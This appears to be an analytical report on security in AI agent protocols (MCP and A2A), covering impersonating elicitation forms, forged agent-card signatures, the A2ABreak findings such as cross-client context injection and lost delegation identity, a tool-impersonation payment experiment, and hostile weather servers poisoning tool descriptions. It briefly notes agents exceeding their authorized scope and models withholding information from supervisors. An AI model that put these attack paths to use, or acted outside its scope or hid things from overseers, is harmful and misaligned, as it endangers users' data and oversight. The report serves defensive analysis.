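
Tying the request to a client's call doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker made the call and the link works outside the client. The server MUST therefore check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, for example by comparing the login in that person's browser with the account behind the call. This rule is more likely to be followed than the ban on asking for passwords, because it applies to an honest server that wants to protect its customers.

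### Mistaking the server's question for the host's

The server writes the text of a form that appears inside an application the employee already trusts. The weather service could answer a forecast request with a message saying that the assistant's session has expired and she needs to log in again. If she thinks the message comes from the assistant, she may type her password into the form or follow the link.

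To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol chapter requires clients to make clear which server sent a request. This is a MUST, stronger than the recommendation to confirm ordinary tool calls. But the chapter doesn't specify the interface design or which name to display. A server supplies its own name, and its operator can choose one that resembles the assistant's. The host would do better to show the name the employee gave the server when she added it, or a remote server's domain, and to keep that label outside the area the server's message can fill.

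Hosts could also reserve a part of the screen or a style of dialog for their own questions, but this helps only if users remember the difference when a form interrupts their work. A host that never asks for a password in a dialog, and tells its users so, gives them a simpler rule to remember.

The same problem arises outside MCP. The Agent Client Protocol, which lets an agent question a user through a client application, bases its elicitation feature on the July 2026 rules. Its clients must likewise identify the agent that is asking, and must show the target host and get consent before opening a link.

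## Remote agents that describe themselves: agent cards, signatures and delegation in A2A

An A2A client gives a remote agent a whole task in ordinary language, whereas an MCP client calls one named tool on a server, with arguments that the user could in principle read. The remote agent decides how to do the task, which tools to use and whether to pass parts of it to other agents. The client chooses the remote agent based on a document written by that agent's publisher.

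### From the card to the result

Suppose the employee's company has no regular travel agency, so her assistant searches a catalogue of agent cards and finds five travel agents that offer to book the flight to Lisbon. Each card lists the agent's skills, each with an ID, a name, a description and tags. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". Publishers must state an agent's addresses accurately, but no similar rule covers its skills.

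The assistant picks the agent whose card lists business fares and visa checks, though its only evidence that the agent offers either is the publisher's claim. If a language model makes the choice, the publisher can make the agent more likely to be picked by writing a better description, regardless of what the agent can do.

The assistant reads on the card how to log in, gets credentials by some process outside A2A, and sends its message. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that no field in that message names the skill the client wants. The remote agent infers it from the text. A company that wants to let its assistants compare fares but not book them can easily write that rule for an MCP server, because each call names its tool, but an A2A message has no equivalent field for the rule to check.

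The travel agent then does the task without showing the client how. A2A makes this a guiding principle, called opaque execution, which lets rival companies' agents cooperate without revealing how their products work. How much this matters to the client depends on how easily the result can be checked. The employee can check a booking reference with the airline, but she can't check a visa assessment without redoing most of the work.

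### What a signature on a card proves

Publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The specification defines four steps for signing a card.

1. It removes the `signatures` field and most properties that only hold a default value.
2. It puts the rest in a standard form, with the keys in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that any two programs get the same text from the same card.
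3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address (`jku`) for the public key.
4. It signs the header and the text with its private key and adds the result to the card.

The client finds the public key, rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill, an address or a login requirement since the publisher signed the card. HTTPS already protects a card on its way from the publisher's domain, but AG2's *card signing*, a documentation page for agent developers, explains that a signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it after a catalogue has stored a copy and passed it on.

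How much the check proves depends on where the client got the key. Suppose an attacker copies a travel company's card, replaces the agent's address with his own, signs the result with his own key and puts that key's address in the header. A client that fetches whatever key the header points to will find the signature valid. To catch the forgery, the client needs a key it already trusts, or a rule that the key must come from the travel company's domain. The specification says only that clients MAY keep a store of trusted keys. Its claim that signatures show a card "originates from the claimed provider" therefore holds only for clients that have tied the key to the provider.

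Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes automated checks on cards, including one that detects whether a publisher has used a signing key copied from a published standards document. The private half of such a key is public, so anyone can forge the signature. According to the same page, unsigned cards are acceptable. The Agentic AI Foundation says the SDKs include functions for signing and verifying cards, so developers don't have to write the cryptography, but they do have to connect the functions.

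If the client trusts the travel company's key, a valid signature shows that the key's holder published exactly this text. It doesn't show that the agent can check visas or that its operator will keep a passport number private. The company can later sign a card with different skills. Because the required header contains no date, an old card still passes verification until the company retires the key. A catalogue could serve last year's card, with an address the company has since given up, and the client would accept it.

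### How A2ABreak examined the specification

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when every party follows the A2A protocol. They analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification. Version 1.0.1 followed in May 2026, and AGNTCY still treated it as the current release in late August.

The researchers assumed that every party, including the attacker, obeys every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, such as card signing. This excludes ordinary carelessness, such as a developer never signing a card. They also assumed that the attacker has a valid login and sends only valid messages. They counted an attack as a vulnerability only if it broke a security goal stated in the specification and no rule, mandatory or optional, prevented it.

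The analysis had three stages. First, the researchers had Claude models go through the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules with capitalised keywords. This produced 929 statements, which they checked against the source text. Second, they built a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that cause transitions between them. Only 283 statements described a state or transition, and removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. Third, the models searched the map for missing safeguards, such as a sensitive step with no authorization rule, and then tried to refute each candidate.

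Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three authors then reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, removed 1 duplicate and rejected 4 because an existing rule prevented the attack. The automated check was supposed to find such rules. Without the manual review, more than a quarter of the distinct findings would have been false.

The paper reports a precision of 73.3 percent (11 of 15) and an F1 score of 84.6 percent. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that a method finds, so these two figures imply a recall of 100 percent. But the researchers had no independent list of A2A's flaws to measure against. The perfect recall seems to mean only that the automated check rejected no genuine candidate, and there may be flaws that none of the five searches found.

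The map probably has gaps as well. On 14 other protocols for which a correct map exists, the same method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even after a language model had matched labels that were worded differently. The map still seemed to help the search for attacks. Given only the text of the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

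Lotfi and colleagues also wrote formal models for three of the findings. A program can search such models for cases that break a stated rule. Each attack appeared in the models with A2A's existing protections in place and disappeared once the researchers added their proposed fix. The models depend on the researchers' reading of the specification. The researchers didn't attack any running agents, so the study can't show how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

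### The eleven findings

The paper explains three of the findings at length. It lists the other eight by name, type and section of the specification, so the table gives only the gist of those.

| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong | Type of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills it doesn't have | Spoofing |
| Discovery | Gap in key trust | A valid signature leads back to a key with no proven tie to the provider | Spoofing |
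| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client enters another client's conversation | Disclosure, tampering |
| Execution | Leakage after revocation | A client that has lost its access keeps receiving updates | Disclosure |
| Execution | Artifact chunk integrity | A client can't confirm a result that arrives in pieces | Tampering |
| Execution | Concurrent access | Something changes between the agent's check and its action | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
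| Execution | Unverified webhook address | The agent sends updates to an address the client may not own | Denial of service, disclosure |
| Interruption | Authorization scope amplification | An authorization ends up wider than the step needed | Elevation of privilege |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Nobody can tell which agent in a chain asked for access | Spoofing, disclosure |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another in a circle | Denial of service |
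| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task waits forever | Denial of service |

### Skills that nobody vouches for

In the first attack that Lotfi and colleagues analyze, an agent advertises skills it lacks in a sensitive field. A client believes the card and sends confidential data, which the agent copies before returning an invented result. In the employee's case, the agent that advertised visa checks would receive her passport number and reply that she needs no visa. A2A would report no error, because an invented artifact has the same form as a real one. If another agent used the answer, the mistake would spread.

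This agent is probably not fully compliant. Under the specification, agents MUST comply with data protection law, and stealing passport numbers usually violates that law. But no message would reveal the violation, so the rule gives the client no practical protection.

The researchers propose that a third party sign a time-limited statement that an agent has a certain skill. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would check that statement with a key it had obtained in advance, ignoring any key address on the agent card. They accept that this wouldn't cover what the agent does once it has the task. An agent that can check visas would get the statement and could still copy the passport number. Someone would also have to test the agents, and because skills are free text, the tester would first have to decide what "visa checks" means.

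### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks under a context ID, which an agent may use to keep a conversation's history. A client may start a new task in an existing conversation by supplying that conversation's context ID. Suppose the travel agent has stored the employee's travel dates and her manager's approval for a business fare. Another customer logs in with his valid account, supplies her context ID and asks for a summary of the arrangements. According to Lotfi and colleagues, no rule requires the agent to check whose conversation it is. The agent may answer from her history, and the other customer's message becomes part of that history and can affect her next booking.

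The paper claims that A2A's binding authorization rules cover only operations on tasks, but the specification is broader. Servers MUST check authorization on every request, and the rule applies to "tasks and other resources", which could well include conversation contexts. However, the same section lets each agent define its own authorization model, so a developer whose model covers tasks but overlooks contexts could still claim to conform. The finding is fair if it means that the specification doesn't explicitly extend the rule to contexts, but weaker if it means that nothing there forbids the attack.

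The attacker also has to know the ID. If the agent generates long random IDs, the attacker can't guess one and needs a leak, perhaps from a log file. But an agent may accept IDs that its clients make up, and those can be predictable. The researchers propose tying each context to the client that created it and rejecting everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share. Any operator can do this without waiting for a new version of A2A.

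### Which agent is asking?

MCP requires a client to show which server is asking the user a question, but in an A2A chain the client may not know which agent is asking. The table traces a request for access to the employee's calendar.

| Step | What happens | Who knows where the request came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks her assistant to book a flight. | |
| 2 | The assistant passes the task to the travel agent, using its own credentials. | |
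| 3 | The travel agent passes part of the task to a scheduling agent run by another company. | |
| 4 | The scheduling agent pauses its task in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and asks for access to her calendar. | The scheduling agent and the travel agent |
| 5 | The travel agent pauses its own task in the same state. | The same two |
| 6 | The assistant asks the employee to authorize access to her calendar. | Neither the assistant nor the employee |

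Lotfi and colleagues trace this to A2A's decision to establish identity at the connection. Each agent can identify its caller, but no field passes on the name of the user, the list of agents in between or the agent that made the original request. An agent that requests authorization must normally include a message explaining what it needs, but each agent in the chain writes its own, so a dishonest travel agent can misdescribe the request or invent one. If the travel agent uses three other agents and each of those uses three more, any of the 13 agents could have caused the prompt on the employee's screen.

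The calendar's provider doesn't learn the chain from A2A either. If the provider uses OAuth, its consent page may name the program requesting access. That would help the employee, but if she had never seen the name before, she still wouldn't know what the program has to do with her flight.

The second danger the researchers describe is credential theft, which depends more on the setup. Under the specification, agents receive credentials outside A2A's messages by default. If they have agreed to pass credentials along the chain instead, every agent on the route can see them. The specification warns of this and says that credentials SHOULD work only for the agent that requested them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this rule when nobody further up the chain knows which agent made the request. The scheduling agent could attach its own key to the request, but a dishonest travel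 agent could swap in a different key before passing the request on.

Even if the employee knew who was asking, she might not know what she was granting. According to a passage in the working draft of A2A quoted by AGNTCY, the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the authorization. The draft forbids agents to treat the paused state as permission in itself, or to assume that one authorization covers later messages in the same task. Beyond that, the developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension has to define what the approval means, including how long it gives access to the employee's calendar.

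### Proposed repairs

Lotfi and colleagues propose adding a signed record that travels with each request and lists the person who started the task and every agent that has passed it on. Each credential would then work at only one service, and only for an agent that can prove it holds the right key.

AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes a similar object. Its sample token lists the user, the agents acting for her, the task, one permitted action on one resource and an expiry time. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Its current software lets an administrator require approval for a particular tool. A person then gets a notification showing the calling agent, the agent being called and the requested tool. This works for a single step between two agents. AGNTCY proposes to connect this approval step to A2A's paused state, so that the person approving it sees both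 the task she originally delegated and the action an agent is now requesting. A service could enforce limits on the action but not on the original task, because the task is only a sentence in ordinary language.

AGNTCY also suggests an extension in which the client states which skill and action it is requesting. This statement is allowed to narrow the client's existing access but not expand it. If a remote agent took it as proof of permission, any client could grant itself more access by asking for it.

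Other proposals concentrate on identity. AGNTCY's Agent Badge wraps an agent card in a signed credential that strangers can verify, although AGNTCY notes that deciding whether to trust the issuer is a separate matter. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an extension that lets a remote agent ask a client for signed credentials during a task. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest short-lived credentials for each task and a shared ledger of revoked ones. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 1 September, would let an agent reveal only part of its card to each client. Some of these credentials could describe an agent's abilities, but an issuer would still have to test those abilities.

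Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A project, along with proposed fixes. They write that its Technical Steering Committee has responded and that they are working with it on the specification, but they don't describe the committee's position or name a change it has accepted. The draft passage that AGNTCY quotes states more plainly what implementers must define, but it doesn't add an owner for contexts or a record of the chain.

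### A matter for companies or for the protocol

Much of this reflects a design choice in the specification. According to its chapter on authentication, "A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications" and relies on established web security. For example, a company that hires a travel agency signs a contract, obtains the agency's key and decides what data to share. Companies also organise access differently, by user, role, project or customer, so a fixed rule on who owns a conversation could hinder teams that share conversations. AGNTCY agrees that A2A's limits here are deliberate, though it does not argue for leaving the gaps unfilled.

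Lotfi and colleagues consider it a mistake to leave context ownership, delegation records and skill attestation to implementers, arguing that this creates gaps attackers can exploit even in deployments that follow every rule. Their method partly assumes that conclusion, because the search excluded intentional design choices but didn't count vague delegation to implementers as one. The specification is explicit that authorization boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol". A reviewer with a different view of what counts as intentional could have removed some of the eleven.

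A better way to settle the dispute is to ask whether one company could close a gap alone.

| Gap | Who could close it alone | What a common rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts without an owner | The remote agent's operator | Clients could expect every conforming agent to do it |
| Unattested skills | A client that tests agents and keeps its own list | Clients could share the results of tests |
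| Identity lost in delegation | Nobody | Every agent would have to pass on the same record |

The researchers have the stronger case on delegation. The employee's company may have a contract with the travel agency, but it has none with the operator of the scheduling agent two steps away, and it can't make that agent fill in a field that A2A doesn't define. If the assistant found the travel agent in a public catalogue, the company may not have a contract with the travel agency either.

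Because execution is opaque, a signed record would not stop a dishonest travel agent from passing the employee's data to someone outside A2A without listing the recipient. The request for her calendar would then appear under the travel agent's own name, so she would at least know whom to hold responsible.

### MCP servers and "full host control"

Lotfi and colleagues contrast A2A's opaque agents with MCP servers, which they describe as "subordinate tool providers under full host control". That is roughly true of a local server in a well-configured sandbox, because the host starts the server, limits what it can reach and can stop it at any time.

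The description doesn't fit a remote server. The host controls whether it connects, what it sends and when it calls a tool, but not the server's code, what data the operator stores or who the operator shares it with. By the paper's own account, MCP has spread to cloud-hosted services. The weather service can sell the employee's destination just as easily as the travel agent can. A remote MCP server may even run an agent of its own behind a tool called `book_flight`, and the host would receive only the tool's definition and its result.

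MCP and A2A differ in how much a request leaves open. An MCP call names a tool and fills in predefined fields, so a host can refuse the tool or check the recipient. An A2A message may say only that the employee needs to be in Lisbon on a certain day. Her company can limit what her assistant puts in that message, but after the message is sent, the company has no more control over the travel agent than over the weather service.

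## Published threat models of agent protocols compared

A threat model sets out assumptions about trust before anyone looks for attacks. It should identify the assets (what needs protection), the adversary, the adversary's powers, and the parties assumed to be honest. These assumptions affect how carefully a system is protected. For example, a company that regards a weather service as a tool under its own control will take fewer precautions than one that regards the service's operator as a stranger.

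For the employee's assistant, the main asset might be her mailbox, and the adversary might be the weather service's operator. He can write any tool definition and return any forecast, but he can't read her laptop's files or intercept her connection to the mail server. Her host and the mail server are honest. Changing an assumption can change which defence is needed. Pinning the weather tool's definition protects her from the operator, but not from a dishonest host, because the host does the pinning. Lotfi and colleagues stated comparable assumptions for A2A, including an attacker with a valid login.

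### How the analysts worked

Five analyses of MCP appeared between December 2025 and May 2026. Two start from earlier research. Gaire and colleagues surveyed the literature and distinguished security failures, which an attacker causes, from safety failures, in which the system does harm while following valid instructions. Acharya and Gupta collected attacks from 12 papers on MCP and 4 surveys on AI agents and merged them into 23 attack vectors.

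Acharya and Gupta described MCP mathematically. In their model, a state records the open connections, what each agent knows and what it may do, and each MCP operation moves the system from one state to the next. They define four properties that should hold throughout.

| Property | What must hold | A breach in the employee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | At every call, the tool's definition is the one the user approved | The host calls the weather tool after its description has changed |
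| Data confinement | Data goes only to servers cleared for it, unless someone authorizes an exception | Text from her email goes to the weather service |
| Privilege boundedness | An agent's permissions stay within its own grant and those of the tools it is using | An assistant with read-only access sends a message |
| Context isolation | What an agent learns from one server enters a call to another only if a policy allows it | "Lisbon", found in her email, goes to the weather service |

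Tool integrity requires def_i(t) = def_approved(t) whenever the agent calls tool t at step i. A program can check this by comparing hashes, as in pinning. Data confinement is harder to check in practice, because every piece of data must keep its sensitivity label even when a language model rewrites it. Acharya and Gupta list tracking data through a model as an unsolved problem.

The other analyses rely more on the specification and on reported faults. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has contributors from Anthropic, Google, IBM and other companies, and the coalition's governing board approved it on 8 January. It sorts threats into twelve categories:

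- authentication and access control
- input validation and the separation of data from instructions
- confidentiality and integrity
- transport security and network isolation
- trust boundaries, resource limits, supply chain and logging

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, reviews the November 2025 specification and public reports of faults, and makes nine recommendations.

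Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identifier. They rated twelve weaknesses in each protocol and found MCP and Agora the riskiest, A2A mostly in the middle, and ANP the best at setup and during updates. They also ran an experiment on MCP, the only test of an attack in the five analyses.

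None of the five lists its honest parties explicitly, so the last column of the table follows from where each analysis places its checks.

| Analysis | Assets | Adversary | Adversary's powers | Parties assumed honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbiaee and colleagues, ratings | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Malicious people and compromised agents, with accidents as a further source of harm | No fixed limits | None identified |
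| Anbiaee and colleagues, experiment | A payment request meant for one provider | The operator of a second server | Can offer a tool with the same name, but can't break into hosts, break cryptography or intercept traffic | User, host, intended provider |
| Gaire and colleagues | The same three properties, plus safe outcomes | Malicious developers, supply-chain attackers, insiders | Publish or alter servers, plant text, misuse legitimate access | Host |
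| Acharya and Gupta | Tool definitions, data, permissions, context | Developers, outsiders, servers | 23 attack vectors | The approving user, the program that enforces the rules, servers within one trust domain |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Credentials, data, code, computing budget | Outsiders, dishonest servers, other customers, infrastructure administrators | 34 listed threats, which vary with the deployment | Varies. In a local deployment, the user's machine |
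| NSA | Sensitive data and the systems that tools can reach | Attackers inside or outside the network | Control inputs, run a server, imitate tool names | The organisation that deploys MCP |

Only the experiment's threat model includes limits on what the attacker can do. Without such limits, a reader can't tell whether a proposed defence is sufficient, because a strong enough attacker could always defeat it.

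### The payment experiment

Anbiaee and colleagues connected a client to two servers that each offered a payment authorization tool with the same name. One server belonged to a bank-approved provider and the other to an attacker. They repeated the same payment task 100 times under each condition and counted how often the client called the attacker's tool.

| How the client chose | Condition | Calls to the attacker |
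|---|---|---|
| First match | Bank's provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match with the task | Only the attacker's description contained signs of trustworthiness | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, ties broken at random | Attacker copied the provider's description | 52 of 100 |

The first three results follow directly from the selection rules, so repeating them 100 times adds little. The fourth is close to chance. The experiment confirms that a client with such a rule can pay through the wrong provider, but does not estimate how many real clients use one. A scoring rule, not a language model, made the choice.

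The researchers attribute the result to MCP's lack of a cryptographic link between a tool and its provider. But the host can already identify the server each tool came from, so if it stores the server's identity with the tool name, it can send the payment through the provider that the company has configured. A signature would help when a provider is new to the host, as long as someone the host trusts vouches for the signer.

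### How far the scores rest on opinion

Anbiaee and colleagues based their 48 ratings entirely on expert judgment. They used a method from NIST, the US standards agency, in which raters score likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The researchers say they had too few public deployments to use incident data. They don't report how many people rated each weakness or how often the raters agreed.

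A small disagreement about likelihood can change a weakness's risk category. A weakness with an impact of 3 is a medium risk if its likelihood is 1 and a high risk if its likelihood is 2. Moving likelihood by one step changes the category in four of the six possible cases.

Some reasons for the ratings are also wrong or out of date. The researchers state that MCP agents share their whole context with tools, but a server receives only what the model or host puts in the call. They also describe A2A's agent cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 allows them to be signed.

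Acharya and Gupta claim that their proposed architecture, MCPShield, covers 91 percent of the threats (21 of 23 attack vectors), while no existing defence covers more than 34 percent. But they designed MCPShield after listing the gaps in existing defences, have not built it, and call the 91 percent theoretical. Their method counts rare and common attacks equally. The 34 percent figure is for a benchmark, which measures attacks but doesn't block them.

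The Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats into three tiers, of 7, 8 and 19 threats, by how specific they are to MCP, and gives no risk scores. It puts poisoned tool descriptions in the first tier and the replacement of benign code after approval in the third, among conventional threats. Anbiaee and colleagues rate MCP's update stage as high risk, which doesn't contradict the third-tier placement because the tiers don't rank threats by danger.

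OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, mainly contributes categories. Acharya and Gupta checked their own categories against its list for language model applications, but say its guidance covers only 17 percent of the threats because it can't enforce anything. MAESTRO is a framework for modelling threats to AI agents. Anbiaee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Habler and colleagues applied it to A2A, with an emphasis on agent cards, authentication and whether tasks run as intended. The Coalition for Secure AI objects that such frameworks expect components to follow predefined logic, which language models don't, but it gives no example of a threat that MAESTRO would miss.

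### Agreement, and its shared sources

All five analyses treat text from servers as a way to manipulate the model. They also find that MCP gives hosts too little evidence of who wrote a tool or whether it has changed, and they recommend some form of signature or cryptographic identity.

This agreement amounts to fewer than five independent confirmations because the sources overlap. The NSA cites the coalition's paper, Maloyan and Namiot's measurements, and Zhao and colleagues' study of tool chains. Anbiaee and colleagues draw on Gaire and colleagues. The NSA and Acharya and Gupta both use Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. The agreement is still credible because anyone can confirm from the specification that descriptions are free text and that no rule requires a signature. The repeated citations don't show how often attackers exploit this.

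### Protocol or deployment

The Coalition for Secure AI describes MCP's "optimistic trust model" between client and server as a fundamental architectural flaw. Acharya and Gupta also blame the design, and want future revisions to require signed tool definitions, signed messages and structured descriptions. The NSA blames both the protocol and its implementations. It calls the protocol underspecified, but concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

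Much of the reported harm comes from ordinary software errors. In one of the coalition's three examples, a flaw at the software company Asana exposed customers' data to other customers and may have affected up to 1,000 enterprises. In another, a flaw in a WordPress plugin used on more than 100,000 sites let attackers gain extra privileges. Only the third, a demonstration on a Supabase database, used prompt injection. The NSA describes a remote code execution flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which its developers fixed in version 0.14.1. Gaire and colleagues cite a test by the company Equixly in which more than 43 percent of MCP server implementations ran unsafe shell commands.

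Incidents like these support the view that the fault lies in deployment, but they are also the easiest to recognise and report. A developer can patch MCP Inspector, but no single patch stops servers from changing definitions after approval, because the protocol permits such changes. The protocol is at fault in that it could require hosts to check for them but doesn't.

### The model and the user as adversaries

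The analyses also differ in how they treat the language model. The Coalition for Secure AI considers it an unreliable component and says server developers shouldn't offer powerful tools on the assumption that the model will use them safely. A tool that runs one prepared database query is safer than one that runs any query the model writes. The NSA adds that the same request can lead to different actions depending on earlier context, which an attacker can prepare. Acharya and Gupta exclude attacks on the model's internal reasoning from their analysis.

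Gaire and colleagues also consider models that pursue the wrong goal or withhold information from their supervisors. The research they cite concerns AI systems in general, not MCP deployments. But in 2026 agents exceeded their authorized scope without an attacker, so a threat model that lists only outside adversaries omits a known danger.

Gaire and colleagues include malicious users in their threat model, such as insiders who use legitimate agents to reach confidential data. The coalition considers dishonest customers of a shared server. Acharya and Gupta mention an earlier study by Hou and colleagues that counted malicious users among four types of attacker, but in their own table they assign 15 attack vectors to outsiders, 7 to developers, 1 to a server and none to users. They define tool integrity by the user's approval, so the property still holds if a dishonest employee approves a hostile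 server.

### The weather server turns hostile

Suppose the employee approves the weather service while its operator is honest, and the operator later turns against her. The NSA gives a related example, in which someone deploys a harmless weather server without restrictions and later repurposes it to handle sensitive data. The table shows how the NSA's recommendations and Acharya and Gupta's properties apply to four things the operator might do.

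| What the operator does | Acharya and Gupta | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to the tool's description | The hash no longer matches, so the host blocks the call | Warns of such changes, but recommends no comparison with the approved version |
| Gets the model to put email text in a weather request | Data confinement forbids it, if the text has kept its label | Weather and mail tools belong in separate zones, and a filtering proxy may catch the data |
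| Gets the model to email a stranger through the mail server | Data confinement may allow it, since the mail server is cleared for mail | With separate zones, the description never reaches a model that can send mail |
| Returns a false forecast under the same definition | All four properties hold | Says to treat outputs as untrusted, but a filter would pass a plausible temperature |

Acharya and Gupta's remedy works earlier, because the host can stop the changed definition before the model reads it. The NSA's separation of servers limits the damage when nobody notices the change or when the description was hostile from the start. A host can do both, but separating the servers may mean that the employee has to type "Lisbon" herself.

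The NSA also advises organisations to prefer a local server for private data. This keeps the data from a remote operator, but because of what a local server can read, it is safe only if organisations also follow the NSA's separate advice to sandbox tools.

### What the July 2026 revision changes

All five analyses predate the current MCP revision, so some of their findings and advice, such as Syed's rule about the opening handshake, no longer apply.

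| Finding or advice | Source | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers can query clients, which opens new attack paths | NSA | A server can ask only in reply to a client's request |
| A server can abuse sampling | Acharya and Gupta | The project has deprecated sampling, but it still works where clients support it |
| An attacker can hijack a session | Acharya and Gupta, Coalition for Secure AI | The protocol has no session IDs, but handles and returned state need protection |
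| Use automatic client registration if a client can't register in advance | Coalition for Secure AI | The project has deprecated this kind of registration |
| Use roots to help isolate servers | Coalition for Secure AI | The project has deprecated roots |

Acharya and Gupta's formal model also needs revision, because its list of operations includes the handshake that used to open a session. The model's four properties don't depend on the handshake.

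The findings the analyses agree on are largely unaffected. Authorization is still optional, descriptions are still free text that doesn't have to be signed, and a host still doesn't have to ask the user again when a definition changes.

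## How a server comes to count as trusted: registries, signatures and attestation

MCP clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a "trusted server", and the November 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol makes the same exception for tool descriptions. Neither the requirement nor the overview defines a trusted server, specifies who decides which servers qualify, or sets a standard of evidence. The developers of the employee's assistant therefore have to decide for themselves whether the weather service qualifies.

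Some clients may not check whether a server is trusted. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) charts how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses annotations to decide whether a tool call needs approval. A self-declared read-only tool counts as low risk and may run without a prompt. The chart has no branch for server trust, although Vaughan quotes the rule that requires this check. The chart comes from a personal website, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's code works.

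### What stands in for a definition

In practice, four things take the place of a definition.

| Stand-in | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar name | The publisher chose that name | An attacker can choose one that differs by a letter |
| A registry entry | The publisher controls an account or domain | Dishonest people have accounts and domains too |
| An administrator's list | Someone at the company accepted the server | The server may have changed since |
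| The user's click | She wanted what the tool offers | She may know nothing about the operator or the code |

The user's decision to install a server probably matters most, since most clients trust any server the user has installed. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 percent told readers to run a package directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. A user who follows such a guide has agreed to run a program, but she probably hasn't considered whether her assistant should rely on the program's labels.

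The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a better arrangement, in which a company bases policy decisions on annotations from its own internal servers and treats those from unfamiliar servers as information only. They call this a design opportunity because few clients offer it.

### What the official Registry verifies

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of servers, still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the catalogue holds metadata, such as a server's name, version and location, but no code. An entry for a weather server might point to a package called `weather-mcp` on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages.

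The Registry checks that publishers control the names they use. A developer with the GitHub username alice can log in to GitHub and publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`. To use a domain name instead, a publisher generates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. The publisher then signs the login with the private key, and the Registry checks the signature against the public key.

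According to the Model Context Protocol guide for publishers, ordinary members of a GitHub organisation can no longer publish under its name. Only owners can, which stops other members from overwriting the organisation's entries.

These checks would keep a stranger from publishing under the travel company's domain, but he could still register a similar domain and pass the same checks for it. Singh notes in *The State of MCP Registries* that such look-alike names remain a problem.

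The Registry leaves code scanning to package stores such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its data. Its maintainers can remove a malicious server by hand. In *The Model Context Protocol Registry*, Berkowitz lists malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work as grounds for removal. But removal comes after publication, so an entry shows only that nobody has removed the server yet.

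The Registry gives some protection against alteration. According to the Model Context Protocol FAQ, publishers can't change a version's metadata after releasing it. For local servers in the MCPB package format, the entry must also contain a hash of the file. The Model Context Protocol guide to package types says the Registry doesn't check this hash, but clients do before installation. A remote server's entry contains only an address.

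The project intends hosts to use marketplaces and other registries that add their own ratings or checks, rather than use the Registry directly. So a host that treats an official entry as a sign of safety is misreading it.

### Vendor directories and company lists

GitHub runs its own directory, which Augment Code describes as curated by signals from code repositories and designed for convenience in code editors. Such signals may help a developer find an active project, but they don't show that anyone has read its code.

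*Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, by the vendor Stacklok, proposes that a curated registry inspect each server's source code to confirm its annotations. Reviewers would check, for example, that a tool labelled read-only changes nothing outside itself. A host could then use the label to decide when to prompt the user. But reviewers would have to repeat the work for every release, and a remote operator may run different code from what they reviewed.

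A company's allowlist has a narrower purpose. Its administrator knows which tools the staff need, can sign a contract with the operator, and can refuse everything else. The company can publish its list as a private registry, which hosts can read through the same interface as the official one. An allowlist can also cover individual tools. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's automated workflows, where a gateway's list determines which tools an agent can see.

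The employee added the weather service from a public list. Under an allowlist, she would have needed the administrator's approval first, but the administrator would have had little more evidence than she did that the service could be trusted. An allowlist helps mainly because the company can do without most servers.

### Four claims behind a signature

Suppose the weather service comes with a valid signature. A user might take it to mean any of four things:

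- The weather company published this.
- Nobody has altered it since.
- Someone reviewed it.
- It behaves as described.

A client can check the first two by computation if it has the right key. The third is only as reliable as the reviewer. A signature can't establish the fourth, because a signer can be mistaken or dishonest about what a program does. If the usual publisher of postmark-mcp had signed its bad release, the release would have passed the first two checks.

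Three proposals would add signatures to MCP in different places.

| Proposal | Who signs | What they sign | Who checks, and when |
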